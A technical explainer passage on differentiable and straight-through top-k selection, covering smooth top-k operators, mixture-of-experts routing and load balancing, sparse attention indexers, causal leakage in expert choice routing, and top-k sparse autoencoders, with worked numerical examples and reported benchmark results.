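With k = 2 and τ′ = 1, this gives 0.60, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.18. These values sum to 1.56 instead of 2, but the forward pass still selects exactly two tokens. Since π_i rises with k, the loss now has a gradient with respect to the budget k as well as the scores. In Shiva-DiT, a small network sets k for each layer and denoising step, and a separate penalty pulls the average towards a target.

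The remaining problem is how the loss depends on π_i. Zhang and colleagues imagine the token split between the two routes, with a share π_i going through the block and 1 − π_i skipping it. The derivative of the loss with respect to π_i is then the effect of sending more input through the block minus the effect of sending more input around it. Each token actually takes only one route, so they keep only the term for that route, which avoids running the model twice. A training step takes 7% longer than for the original model, compared with 65% longer for DiffCR, an earlier method that learns the budget by running the model at two budgets.

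Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is biased. They tested it on a block of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an openly available image model, where its cosine similarity with the full two-route formula averaged 0.54. But that formula is itself only a model of the selection, so they also measured how the loss changed when the block processed different tokens at a fixed budget. The estimator's similarity with this measured effect averaged 0.12 and was positive in 68% of draws. A standard straight-through method with Gumbel noise scored about the same, at 0.11. In a wider test over seven combinations of layer, step and budget, the average ranged from −0.05 to 0.30. A gradient this weakly aligned can still train a router over many steps, but a single update is a poor guide to which tokens matter.

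The trained system still works well. Zhang and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images with a reference set. Lower scores are better.

| Model | FID | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.86 | 1.00× |
| Fine-tuned, all tokens | 13.22 | 1.00× |
| DiffCR | 17.51 | 1.14× |
| Shiva-DiT, 80% budget | 13.83 | 1.25× |
| Shiva-DiT, 60% budget | 16.42 | 1.54× |

The faster 60% version matches the original model but loses some quality compared with the fine-tuned one, which is the fairer comparison because it had the same training data and still used every token. The 60% version does worst on logos, where most prompts require text and few tokens are redundant.

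A separate experiment tested the learned budget against two alternatives, all at an average budget of about 60%. A fixed k gave an FID of 21.76, a hand-designed schedule 17.83, and the learned schedule 17.36. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying k across layers and steps, and only a little from learning the schedule by gradient descent.

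## Smooth versions of top-k

The stand-ins for the selection mask in TopKLoRA and Shiva-DiT resembled it only loosely. One gave an entry more than 1, and the other summed to 1.56 when two tokens were selected. A smooth top-k is a differentiable function that takes n scores x and returns a soft mask p meeting four requirements:

1. Every p_i is between 0 and 1.
2. The p_i sum to exactly k.
3. A higher score never gets a lower p_i.
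4. As a temperature t falls to zero, p approaches the selection mask, unless the k-th and (k+1)-th scores tie.

The second requirement makes the scores compete. Applying a separate sigmoid to each score would satisfy the first and third requirements, but a network could then keep everything by raising all its scores.

### The threshold operator

One solution subtracts the same threshold b from every score:

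p_i = σ((x_i − b)/t), with b chosen so that Σ p_i = k

Here σ is the sigmoid. As b rises, the sum falls continuously from n to 0, so exactly one b gives a sum of k, and it can be found by bisection. For the usual example, x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) with k = 2, a temperature of 0.5 gives b ≈ 1.91 and p ≈ (0.90, 0.55, 0.50, 0.06). As t falls to zero, b tends to 1.95, halfway between the second and third scores.

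Amos, Koltun and Kolter (2019), in *The Limited Multi-Label Projection Layer*, obtain this operator by adding an entropy term to the linear programme behind top-k. With a temperature included, the problem is to maximise

Σ p_i x_i − t Σ [p_i ln p_i + (1 − p_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

over vectors that sum to k. At the maximum, x_i − t ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) has the same value for every i. Calling this value b and solving for p_i gives the sigmoid. The entropy term keeps the solution inside the hypersimplex, so it no longer jumps from corner to corner. On a graphics processor (GPU), Amos and colleagues test 100 values of b at once and usually reach full precision in fewer than ten rounds.

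The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of p with respect to x, shows which entries compete. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization*, derive it step by step. Raising x_j raises p_j directly, but it also raises b, which lowers every p_i. Let v_i = p_i(1 − p_i). Since the sum stays at k, its derivative is zero, which gives ∂b/∂x_j = v_j/Σv. The Jacobian is therefore

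(diag(v) − vvᵀ/Σv)/t

In the example, v is about (0.09, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05). Raising the third score changes the four outputs at rates of about −0.07, −0.19, 0.31 and −0.04, which sum to zero before rounding. The second output accounts for 63% of the total decrease because its score is also close to the threshold. The first and fourth outputs decrease little because they are already near 1 and 0.

Training doesn't have to build this n × n matrix. If g is the gradient with respect to p, the gradient with respect to x is (v∘g − (v·g/Σv)v)/t. Under the earlier loss (y₃ − 1.9)², with y = p∘x, the third score gets a gradient of about −2.1 and the second about +0.7. Training therefore raises the third score and lowers the second, whereas with the hard mask every gradient was zero. The derivative of p_i with respect to k is v_i/Σv, so a network can learn k too.

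Jeon and colleagues use the operator to train a network that forecasts share returns, so that the forecaster learns from errors in the final portfolio. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the return divided by its volatility. With a target of 16 out of 162 Korean shares, their method scored 1.96, against 1.37 for the best method that trained the forecaster separately. With a target of 5 out of 47 European shares, a separately trained method did slightly better, scoring 0.98 against 0.96. These comparisons are between whole pipelines, so they don't isolate the effect of the smooth selection. The paper also describes the operator as enforcing an exact number of holdings, but requiring the entries to sum to k doesn't limit how many are nonzero, and all four are nonzero in the example.

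### Other penalties, transport and noise

Replacing the entropy with a quadratic penalty gives a soft mask with exact zeros. Each entry of the mask is (x_i − b)/t, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and with k = 1 this is sparsemax. In the example, t = 0.5 gives (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0), but only the two middle entries receive gradients. When t is below 0.1, the gap between the second and third scores, the output is the hard mask and no entry receives a gradient. Amos and colleagues chose entropy partly to avoid such sparse gradients.

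Their paper compares two related methods. Constrained sparsemax uses the quadratic penalty, while constrained softmax keeps only the p_i ln p_i half of the entropy. Constrained softmax amounts to a softmax with entries capped at 1, and gives (1, 0.54, 0.44, 0.03) here. The capped entry again gets no gradient.

The quadratic solution also isn't differentiable where an entry reaches 0 or 1. In 2023, Michael Sander and colleagues used a different norm in the penalty to make the output both sparse and differentiable. Zhu and colleagues timed this operator on a GPU at 517 milliseconds for 1,000 scores, compared with 4 to 6 milliseconds for the other methods that compute a soft mask directly.

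*Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (2020), by Yujia Xie and colleagues, treats selection as moving mass. Each item sends one unit to two bins, "keep" with room for k units and "discard" with room for n − k. An entropy term lets an item split its unit between the bins, and the share it sends to "keep" is its p_i. If the cost of sending a unit is the squared distance from the item's score to 1 for "keep" or to 0 for "discard", the two costs differ by a linear function of the score, 2x_i − 1. The solution is then the sigmoid threshold again, with t equal to half the weight on the entropy. It is computed differently, typically by rescaling the amounts sent to match the item totals and the bin totals in turn until both are right. Xie and colleagues applied their operator to nearest-neighbour classification, to beam search (which keeps the k best partial sentences while generating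 text) and to sparse attention for translation.

Quentin Berthet and colleagues developed random perturbation in 2020. It adds noise to the scores, applies hard top-k and averages the masks over many draws. Each mask selects exactly k items, so the average sums to k. With the Gumbel noise described earlier, the exact averages in the example are (0.86, 0.53, 0.48, 0.13). A finite number of draws gives only estimates of these values, which can break the third requirement. With 100 draws, the estimate for the third entry exceeds the estimate for the second about 30% of the time.

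### LapSum and Fast LapSum

The cumulative distribution function of any symmetric, everywhere-positive density can replace the sigmoid. Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025) prove in *LapSum* that the result still sums to k and approaches the hard mask. They choose the Laplace distribution because it gives a formula for b. Its cumulative distribution function F(u) is ½e^u when u ≤ 0 and 1 − ½e^(−u) otherwise.

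Suppose b lies between 1.9 and 2.0 in the example. Two scores are then above it and two below, and the condition that the outputs sum to 2 becomes

e^((b−3)/t) + e^((b−2)/t) = e^((1.9−b)/t) + e^((0.5−b)/t)

Factoring out the terms that contain b on each side leaves one equation for e^(2b/t). At t = 0.5 the solution is b ≈ 1.93, with outputs (0.94, 0.56, 0.47, 0.03). In general the equation is quadratic in e^(b/t), and its coefficients are running totals over the sorted scores, so sorting takes most of the computation time. The Jacobian has the same form as before, with v_i replaced by the smaller of p_i and 1 − p_i.

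LapSum's accuracy gains over other smooth operators are small. Struski and colleagues trained image classifiers with losses that reward ranking the correct label among the top five. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifier trained with LapSum ranked the correct label first for 63.2% of images, compared with 62.0% for the best alternative under the same loss. On a dataset with over 10,000 classes, the figures were 40.5% and 40.2%, averaged over two seeds. For nearest-neighbour classification of CIFAR-10, LapSum reached 92.2%, slightly below the 92.6% published for optimal transport.

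Fast LapSum, the operator of Antczak and colleagues, computes the same function without sorting every score. If ε is Laplace noise of width t, then p_i is the probability that x_i + ε is at least b. A randomly chosen score with noise added therefore exceeds b with probability k/n, so sampling can locate b approximately. For a million scores, the method draws about 10,000 noisy samples and uses them to set lower and upper bounds on b. It then sorts only the scores between the bounds. The remaining scores still contribute to the sum, but two exponential totals account for them. A further pass checks that b lies between the bounds. If it doesn't, the method widens them, and after four failures it sorts all the scores.

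On an Nvidia GH200, Fast LapSum took 0.92 milliseconds for a million scores, 7.2 for 100 million and 122 for a billion. The earlier LapSum code took 55.6 seconds for a billion, or 457 times as long. Part of the speedup comes from replacing the repeated bisection that the earlier code used to find b. At 100 million scores, a full sort and the closed formula cut the time from 5,241 to 1,191 milliseconds, and sampling cut it to 7.2. Sampling is less reliable at the largest sizes, and 60% of the calls with a billion scores needed more than one attempt.

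For shorter vectors, the extra steps make Fast LapSum slower than simpler methods. Antczak and colleagues also timed a forward and backward pass with k = n/2, in milliseconds:

| Scores | Fast LapSum | LapSum | DFTopK | Optimal transport | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 29.8 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 29.2 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 | 4.37 | 0.80 | 28.9 | 0.56 |
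| 1,000,000 | 2.56 | 46.6 | 6.55 | 28.7 | 3.88 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.35 | 144 | 23.1 | 58.6 | 11.5 |

### DFTopK and the cost of an inexact sum

DFTopK, which Zhu and colleagues developed at Kuaishou, uses the sigmoid but sets b halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores at every temperature instead of solving for it. Finding these two scores takes time proportional to n on average, without a full sort. In the example, b is 1.95, and at t = 0.5 the outputs are (0.89, 0.52, 0.48, 0.05), which sum to 1.94.

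The error can be much larger when k is a small fraction of n, because many rejected scores each contribute a little. Antczak and colleagues measured a sum of about 3.46k with Gaussian scores, t = 1 and k = n/16. The sum approaches k only as the temperature falls.

Setting the threshold this way also changes the gradients, because only the two scores that define b can move it. Suppose exactly k items are correct and the loss is cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. If the values p sum to exactly k, the competition term in the Jacobian cancels and score i gets the gradient (p_i − y_i)/t, where y_i is 1 for a correct item and 0 otherwise. DFTopK gives the same gradient to all but the two boundary scores, which each get an extra −(Σp − k)/(2t). If the sum is too large, this term raises both scores and therefore the threshold. Zhu and colleagues present it as an advantage that only two scores are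 affected, but the extra term can be very large when the sum is far from k.

The test of DFTopK used a public dataset from a two-stage recommendation system and measured how many of ten correct items survived both stages. DFTopK kept 40.4%, LapSum 39.2% and Sander's operator 34.4%. NeuralSort, which builds an n × n table of each item's probability of holding each rank, kept 38.2%. Each result comes from one random seed, so the difference between DFTopK and LapSum may not be meaningful.

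In a 15-day test on a live advertising system, revenue was 0.57% higher with DFTopK than with NeuralSort when both used the same training data. DFTopK is faster, and using the time saved to train on more rejected items raised the gain to 1.77%. These results support replacing NeuralSort, but there was no comparison with an operator whose outputs sum to exactly k.

### The temperature trade-off

Every operator here has the same difficulty with temperature. The table shows the sigmoid threshold applied to the example. The third score is close to the threshold in every row, and the fourth is well below it.

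| t | Soft mask | Slope of p₃ in x₃ | Slope of p₄ in x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.64, 0.52, 0.51, 0.34) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | (0.90, 0.55, 0.50, 0.06) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | (1.00, 0.62, 0.38, 0.00) | 1.18 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00) | 0.33 | about 10⁻⁶¹ |

At a high temperature t, every score gets a useful gradient, but every item also has a substantial weight. If the items are experts or blocks of text, the network must then process all of them, which removes the saving top-k was meant to provide. At a low temperature, the mask is nearly sparse, but only scores near the threshold get a useful gradient. With a million standard Gaussian scores, k = 62,500 and t = 0.01, only about 7,400 scores are within 3t of the threshold, and this number shrinks in proportion to t. As t falls, the slopes for the scores still near the threshold first grow, as in the table, and then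 vanish too once no score is close enough to the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues found that training failed at a very low temperature. In their recommendation test, the system kept only 9.6% of the correct items at a temperature of 0.0001, compared with 35.6% at 0.01, 39.0% at 1 and 40.4% at 1,000. The result barely changed at 10,000. At a temperature of 1,000, the soft mask is close to 0.5 everywhere unless the scores differ by hundreds, so the success of the best setting may have had little to do with approximating top-k. The nearly uniform mask did no harm in this system because it was used only in the training loss. At test time, the system ranked the scores.

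### Annealing and a hard forward pass

A soft mask inside the network is harder to remove after training. At t = 0.5, the example's masked values p∘x are about (2.70, 1.09, 0.94, 0.03), while hard top-k gives (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0). The Euclidean distance between these vectors is about 1.34, so switching to hard top-k after training would give later layers quite different inputs from those they were trained on.

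Annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it during training. At t = 0.01, the distance in the example is only 0.02. But if the second and third scores tie at 2.0, each gets a weight of about 0.5 however low the temperature is. The soft output is then close to (3, 1, 1, 0), which is 1.41 from the hard one, the same minimum error found earlier for any continuous approximation. Annealing reduces the share of inputs for which the soft and hard outputs are far apart, but not the largest distance between them.

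The temperature schedule does not fully control how hard the selection is. The soft mask depends only on x/t, the ratio of the scores to the temperature, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. This can help, since scores that move apart leave fewer near-ties. Antczak and colleagues say that scores often separate into a suppressed group and an enhanced group during training.

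Researchers used annealing to prune three-dimensional scenes made of up to millions of small translucent blobs called Gaussians. Over 2,000 training steps, they lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.1 and reduced the soft budget from all the Gaussians to 30% of them. They then kept the highest-scoring 30%, removed the selector and trained the remaining Gaussians for another 18,000 steps. Across 13 scenes, image quality fell by an average of 0.05 decibels and rendering was 1.9 times as fast. Choosing the same number of Gaussians by how much of the image they covered lowered image quality by about 0.26 decibels. The long retraining let the remaining Gaussians adapt to the hard selection, so the result is little guide to how much quality a network would lose if it had to switch to hard selection without retraining.

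The other remedy is a straight-through estimator that takes its gradients from the smooth operator. The network then trains with the same top-k selection it will use after training, but the gradients have the bias described earlier.

Antczak and colleagues combined this with annealing to find small sets of pixels that make an image classifier fail when changed. With 100 pixels, they succeeded on 78.6% of images for one classifier and 92.6% for another, compared with 47.0% and 66.3% for the better of two existing methods. They didn't compare the smooth operator with other surrogates or a soft forward pass, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

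This task also suits the method because every pixel has a replacement colour, whether or not the mask selects it, so the gradient for each mask entry can reflect what that pixel would contribute. The contribution of an unselected expert is unknown if the expert never ran. Setting its entry of g to zero still gives its score a gradient through b, but that gradient depends only on whether the selected items helped or hurt. The missing expert has to be run to determine whether it would have done better.

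## Expert routing and sparse attention in language models

Running every expert on every token would show which experts work best, but expert layers reduce computation by running only some of them. Routers therefore learn mainly from the experts they select. Sparse attention has the same problem on a larger scale, because each token may have to select about 2,000 earlier tokens out of more than 100,000.

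### The router's gradient

A common kind of expert layer applies softmax to all the router's scores z, then multiplies the output E_i(x) of each chosen expert by its softmax weight p_i. If S is the set of chosen experts, the layer's output is

y = Σ_{i∈S} p_i E_i(x)

Let a_i be the dot product of E_i(x) with the gradient of the loss with respect to y. It measures how fast the loss rises as the layer adds more of expert i's output, so a negative value means that the expert helps. As long as the selection stays the same, the chain rule gives

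∂L/∂z_j = p_j (a_j − m) if expert j is in S  
∂L/∂z_j = −p_j m if it is not

where m = Σ_{i∈S} p_i a_i. The second line comes entirely from the softmax denominator, since raising any score lowers the weights of the chosen experts.

This example uses the usual scores, (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5), with k = 2. The weights are about 0.56, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.05. The first expert helps (a₁ = −1), the second hurts (a₂ = 1), the third would have helped far more than the first (a₃ = −5), and the fourth would have made no difference (a₄ = 0). The table shows the gradient for each score. The last row is the straight-through gradient, which needs the outputs of all four experts.

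| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all scores | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Softmax over the chosen scores | −0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through, all experts run | 0.16 | 0.47 | −0.69 | 0.06 |

With softmax over all scores, training lowers the third expert's score, although that expert was the best choice. The scores of all unselected experts fall because the chosen pair helped on balance, and they would all have risen if the pair had hurt. *VER* (2025), a paper on robot vision, describes these updates as weak and indirect, and notes that an expert might never return to the top k even if it would lower the loss.

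The second row covers layers that apply softmax only to the chosen scores. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradient for this case, which is exactly zero for the scores that were not chosen. With k = 1, the only weight is always 1, so even the chosen score gets no gradient from the loss.

### Load balancing

Experts that the router selects early in training get more training, which makes them better and raises their scores further. Without intervention, routers usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of the experts, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains. The rarely used experts waste memory, and the busiest expert can delay the whole layer.

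The standard response is a second loss. *ST-MoE* (2022) gives it as

α N Σ_i f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the expert's average softmax weight over the batch. The share f_i is a count, so its derivative is zero and the gradient flows through P_i. Weight on a busy expert costs more than weight on an idle one, so training moves scores towards the idle experts. Every score gets this gradient, whether or not the router chose the expert.

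Uniform routing does not always minimise this loss, although *ST-MoE* claims that it does. Suppose three tokens give two experts weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and a fourth gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The experts' shares of the tokens are then 0.75 and 0.25 and their average weights are 0.385 and 0.615, so the loss is 0.885α, compared with α for uniform routing. The loss still usually spreads the load. *ST-MoE* sets α to 0.01, since a much smaller value has little effect and a much larger one can make the model worse at predicting text.

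*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids this compromise by adding a bias to each expert's score only when selecting experts. A simple rule raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones, so balancing adds no gradient to the main loss. DeepSeek-V3 uses this method. Both methods give more experts tokens to learn from, but neither shows which expert would have been best for a given token.

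### Estimating what the other experts would have done

*Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Default MoE, which keeps a running average of each expert's past outputs and uses it in place of the output whenever the expert doesn't run. The layer adds up all N terms but computes only k experts. In the example, if the third expert's average output had a slope of −2, its score would get a gradient of −0.24 instead of +0.07, so training would raise the score.

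Panda and colleagues argue that the error in this estimate averages to zero. That would be true if the average covered all tokens, but it covers only those the router sent to the expert, which may differ systematically from the rest. The average is also the same for every token, although its effect on the loss varies between tokens.

Default MoE was tested on models with 1.96 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, one of them active. After 320 billion tokens, it averaged 43.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for ordinary top-k, and scored higher on all ten. It needed 9% fewer tokens to reach the same prediction error, but each step took about 2% longer. The advantage persisted in models of up to 7.33 billion parameters, where the slowdown was only 0.2%. With 32 experts, however, the rate at which old outputs lose weight in the running average needed careful tuning.

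An earlier method, SparseMixer, estimates the missing gradient terms with a second-order approximation. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, report that it made training converge up to twice as fast. Panda and colleagues found SparseMixer clearly worse than Default MoE over the first 10 billion tokens. That test may have been too short, because they also cite a report by SparseMixer's developers that the method lags behind ordinary top-k for the first 500 billion tokens.

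### ReLU routing

*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces top-k routing with a ReLU. The router applies the ReLU to each expert's score and uses the result as that expert's weight, so an expert runs only if its score is positive. The weight is close to zero when the expert switches on or off, so the output doesn't jump as it does with top-k.

Without top-k, nothing fixes the number of active experts. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the weights. The penalty is larger for experts that process more tokens, so it also balances the load. After each step, they multiply its coefficient by 1.2 if too many experts were active and divide it by 1.2 if too few were. At first each expert processes more than half of the tokens, but the number of active experts falls to the target within about the first 100 of 60,000 steps. After that, the average per token stays near k, but individual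 tokens can use more or fewer experts.

This routing, which Wang and colleagues call fully differentiable, solves only the problem of jumps. The routing function has zero slope at negative scores, so an inactive expert gets no gradient from that token, not even the one that a softmax denominator would provide. The short dense phase may help, because every expert learns something before the router starts to exclude it.

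After 30 billion tokens, a ReMoE model with 182 million active parameters averaged 40.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 39.7% for top-k routing, 38.4% for SparseMixer-v2 and 38.2% for a model without experts. ReMoE was better than top-k on five benchmarks, equal on one and worse on one. It also had lower validation loss than top-k in every configuration tested, with up to 978 million active parameters and 128 experts, even though Wang and colleagues gave the top-k models extra training steps to match the computation.

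*ProbMoE* (2026) instead makes the choice of experts probabilistic, which is meant to make training more stable. Other recent work deals with the jumps in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. Generation and training often run on different software, and a small numerical difference near a tie can select a different expert. Training would then update experts that didn't produce the answer. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek records which experts the model used during generation and forces the same choice in training, which the company found crucial for stability.

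### Training a token selector

DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses top-k in its attention layers. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I_ts = Σ_j w_tj ReLU(q_tj · k_s)

Here j runs over the indexer's few heads, the queries q and weights w come from token t, and the key k_s comes from token s. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is 1/64 of a 131,072-token text. The indexer still scores every pair, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

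The index scores I select the tokens that attention uses but don't multiply anything, so the language-modelling loss gives them no gradient. DeepSeek trains the indexer to match the attention weights. In a warm-up of 1,000 steps, the model uses full attention and only the indexer's weights are updated. For each token, the target p is the sum of the attention weights over all heads, rescaled to total 1. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far softmax(I) is from p. Its gradient with respect to a score is softmax(I) minus p at that position.

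Suppose four earlier tokens have index scores of (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) and full attention weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1). A softmax over the index scores gives the third token a weight of 0.19, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is 0.19 − 0.5 = −0.31, and gradient descent raises the score. Unlike a router, the indexer has a correct target for every item, because full attention computes a weight for each token.

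This ends with the warm-up. For the next 15,000 steps, the whole model adapts to sparse attention, and the indexer's loss covers only the selected tokens. With k = 2 and a single head, the attention weights of the first two tokens become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The indexer predicts 0.73 and 0.27, so its loss is close to zero even though it left out the third token, which had half the attention. That token gets no gradient, so the indexer can correct the mistake only indirectly, through what it learns from other tokens. DeepSeek also blocks gradients between the indexer and the main model, so the indexer learns only from its own loss and the main model only from the language-modelling loss.

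DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous version, and the sparse model scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts. However, the sparse model had also trained on about 946 billion additional tokens, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the selection. Training an indexer to imitate attention scores also has a limit, because a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the prediction much. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026), which adds indexers to Llama 3 models with frozen weights, therefore uses a loss on the final logits as well as one on the attention scores.

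DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) combines selection with compression. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes 21 layers that select 512 entries with an indexer and 20 that read a version of the text compressed 128 to 1. Scoring every earlier token still takes compute, and *AttentionIndex* (2026) tries to avoid this scoring with an approximate search. It measures success by recall, the share of the indexer's true top k that the search finds, so high recall does not show that the indexer chose the right tokens.

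### Selections that depend on later tokens

The indexer ranks only earlier tokens, so it respects the causal mask. In expert choice routing (Zhou, Lei et al., *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, 2022), each expert takes the k tokens that score highest for it, instead of each token choosing k experts. This gives every expert the same number of tokens without a balancing loss, but it does not respect the causal mask.

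If an expert selects the two highest-scoring of four tokens, and their scores are 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 in the order of the text, it selects the first two. If the fourth token were different and scored 2.5, the expert would select the first and fourth instead. The output at the second token therefore depends on the fourth, even if the attention layers have a causal mask. A model that generates text one token at a time can't make this selection at the second token, because the fourth doesn't exist yet.

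During training, the choice also leaks information about the words the model has to predict. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) measures this leak as the fewest bits of advice that someone who sees the scores one by one would need to make the same selections. When two of four tokens are selected, the advice has to distinguish all six possible pairs, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

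*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* estimates that a model with nine layers and 16 experts could leak 50 bits per token, more than enough to identify the next token. In the paper's experiments, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Such a leak is easy to miss because, as *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) points out, it improves the measures developers use to compare models.

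This makes some of the evidence for expert choice hard to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, expert choice reached the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) as token choice in less than half the training steps, but a leak could account for part of that. A leak is less likely to affect their fine-tuning results, because the tasks mostly involve classifying a complete text. With 64 experts in their largest model, expert choice averaged 92.6 on 11 such tasks, compared with 90.3 for top-2 token choice. In the ReMoE comparison, expert choice did worse, scoring 38.5% compared with 39.7% for token choice.

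*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of selection to skip whole transformer blocks. In the best version, every other block processes only 256 of 2,048 tokens, and the remaining tokens skip the block unchanged. The router's score multiplies the block's output, so the router gets a gradient from the selected tokens, but without a softmax it gets none from the rest. One model matched the loss of the best ordinary transformer trained with the same compute, and its training steps were about 60% faster.

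To generate text, Raposo and colleagues replace the ranking with a separate decision for each token. One method adds a loss that pushes the sigmoid of r above 0.5 for tokens in the top k and below 0.5 for the others, which worsens language modelling by 0.2% to 0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict the selection, without affecting the main model. In the four-token example, a cutoff of 1.95 would keep the first two tokens without looking ahead. If the last token scored 2.5, the same cutoff would keep three.

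The separate predictor soon exceeded 97% accuracy. Always predicting "skip" would be right for 87.5% of tokens, and a 3% error rate means about 61 wrong decisions per sequence, in which 256 tokens are selected. But switching to the predictor caused little loss of quality on 500 million tokens of new text. This suggests that the models did not rely much on information from later tokens.

Later methods avoid the ranking in training too. Expert threshold routing compares scores with a threshold, and ReMoE does the same with a threshold of zero. Ordinary token choice is also causal, but limiting how many tokens an expert can process may make it non-causal. *Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a version in which an overfull expert drops the tokens with the lowest scores, so a later token can displace an earlier one. Giving priority to earlier tokens in the same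 text prevents this.

### Interpreting routed models

With the selection and weights held fixed, an expert layer's output is exactly the sum of the chosen experts' contributions, but this doesn't explain why those experts were chosen. If each expert handled one subject, such as medicine or Spanish text, naming the subject would explain the choice. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether experts specialise in this way in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B.

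For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted when the router would select it. They sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in collections of unrelated features. They suggest that features which rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, and that load balancing may encourage this by splitting up tokens on the same subject.

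They test the simpler idea as if it predicted a single group, which is somewhat unfair because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. Random assignment would give about 16.6 groups, so the experts are also noticeably more coherent than chance.

Lasy and colleagues then had a language model write a description of each expert from its 45 most predictive latents. A second model used the description to judge whether passages contained tokens that the router had sent to that expert. They scored these judgements with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Always answering yes would score 0.26.

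| Description based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has the most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Autoencoder latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The latents clearly help, but the descriptions still match too many passages. For gpt-oss-20b, precision was about 0.47, so more than half of the passages that seemed to match an expert's description contained no token routed to that expert.

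Lasy and colleagues discuss other 2026 studies that seem to show clearer specialisation. One removed half of a model's experts while preserving most of its ability to write code, and another switched safety refusals on and off by disabling a few experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that such experiments show that an expert contributes to a behaviour, not that it does nothing else. Someone who traces an answer to an expert therefore still has to find out which of the expert's functions was involved.

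Single experts may also be the wrong unit to interpret. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these combinations, or a token's path through several layers, might be easier to understand. Models with far more experts seem more interpretable, but using that many experts is inefficient for the available computation. The quality of the explanations also depends on the autoencoders. In gpt-oss-20b, latents predicted routing worst at the layer where the autoencoder reconstructed the activations least accurately. These autoencoders also use forms of top-k to choose their own latents.

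## Top-k in sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

The designers of a sparse autoencoder have to decide how many latents may describe each input. Training only to minimise reconstruction error doesn't produce a sparse code, because extra active latents usually lower the error. Early sparse autoencoders for language models added an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the latents' values. Many newer ones use top-k or a variant of it.

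### From a penalty to a budget

The L1 penalty removes weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones. With a weight of λ, it acts like the shifted ReLU described earlier, which subtracts λ from every score and sets negative results to 0. For the usual scores, (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5), leaving exactly two latents active requires a λ between 1.9 and 2.0. At 1.95 the code is (1.05, 0.05, 0, 0), while top-2 gives (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0). Training can't fully undo this, because smaller values always cost less under the penalty. (Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary directions, since otherwise the autoencoder could evade the penalty with small values and long directions.)

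In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measure shrinkage by the factor that best relates the size of the reconstructions to that of the inputs. A factor of 1 means no bias. An autoencoder that always returned 2.5 units along a direction where the input had 3.0 would have a factor of 0.83.

The penalty also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so researchers have to train with several values of λ and see how many latents each one leaves active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by using the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013. It selects latents by top-k, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues report better reconstruction at a given sparsity, and they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations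 from 40 billion tokens.

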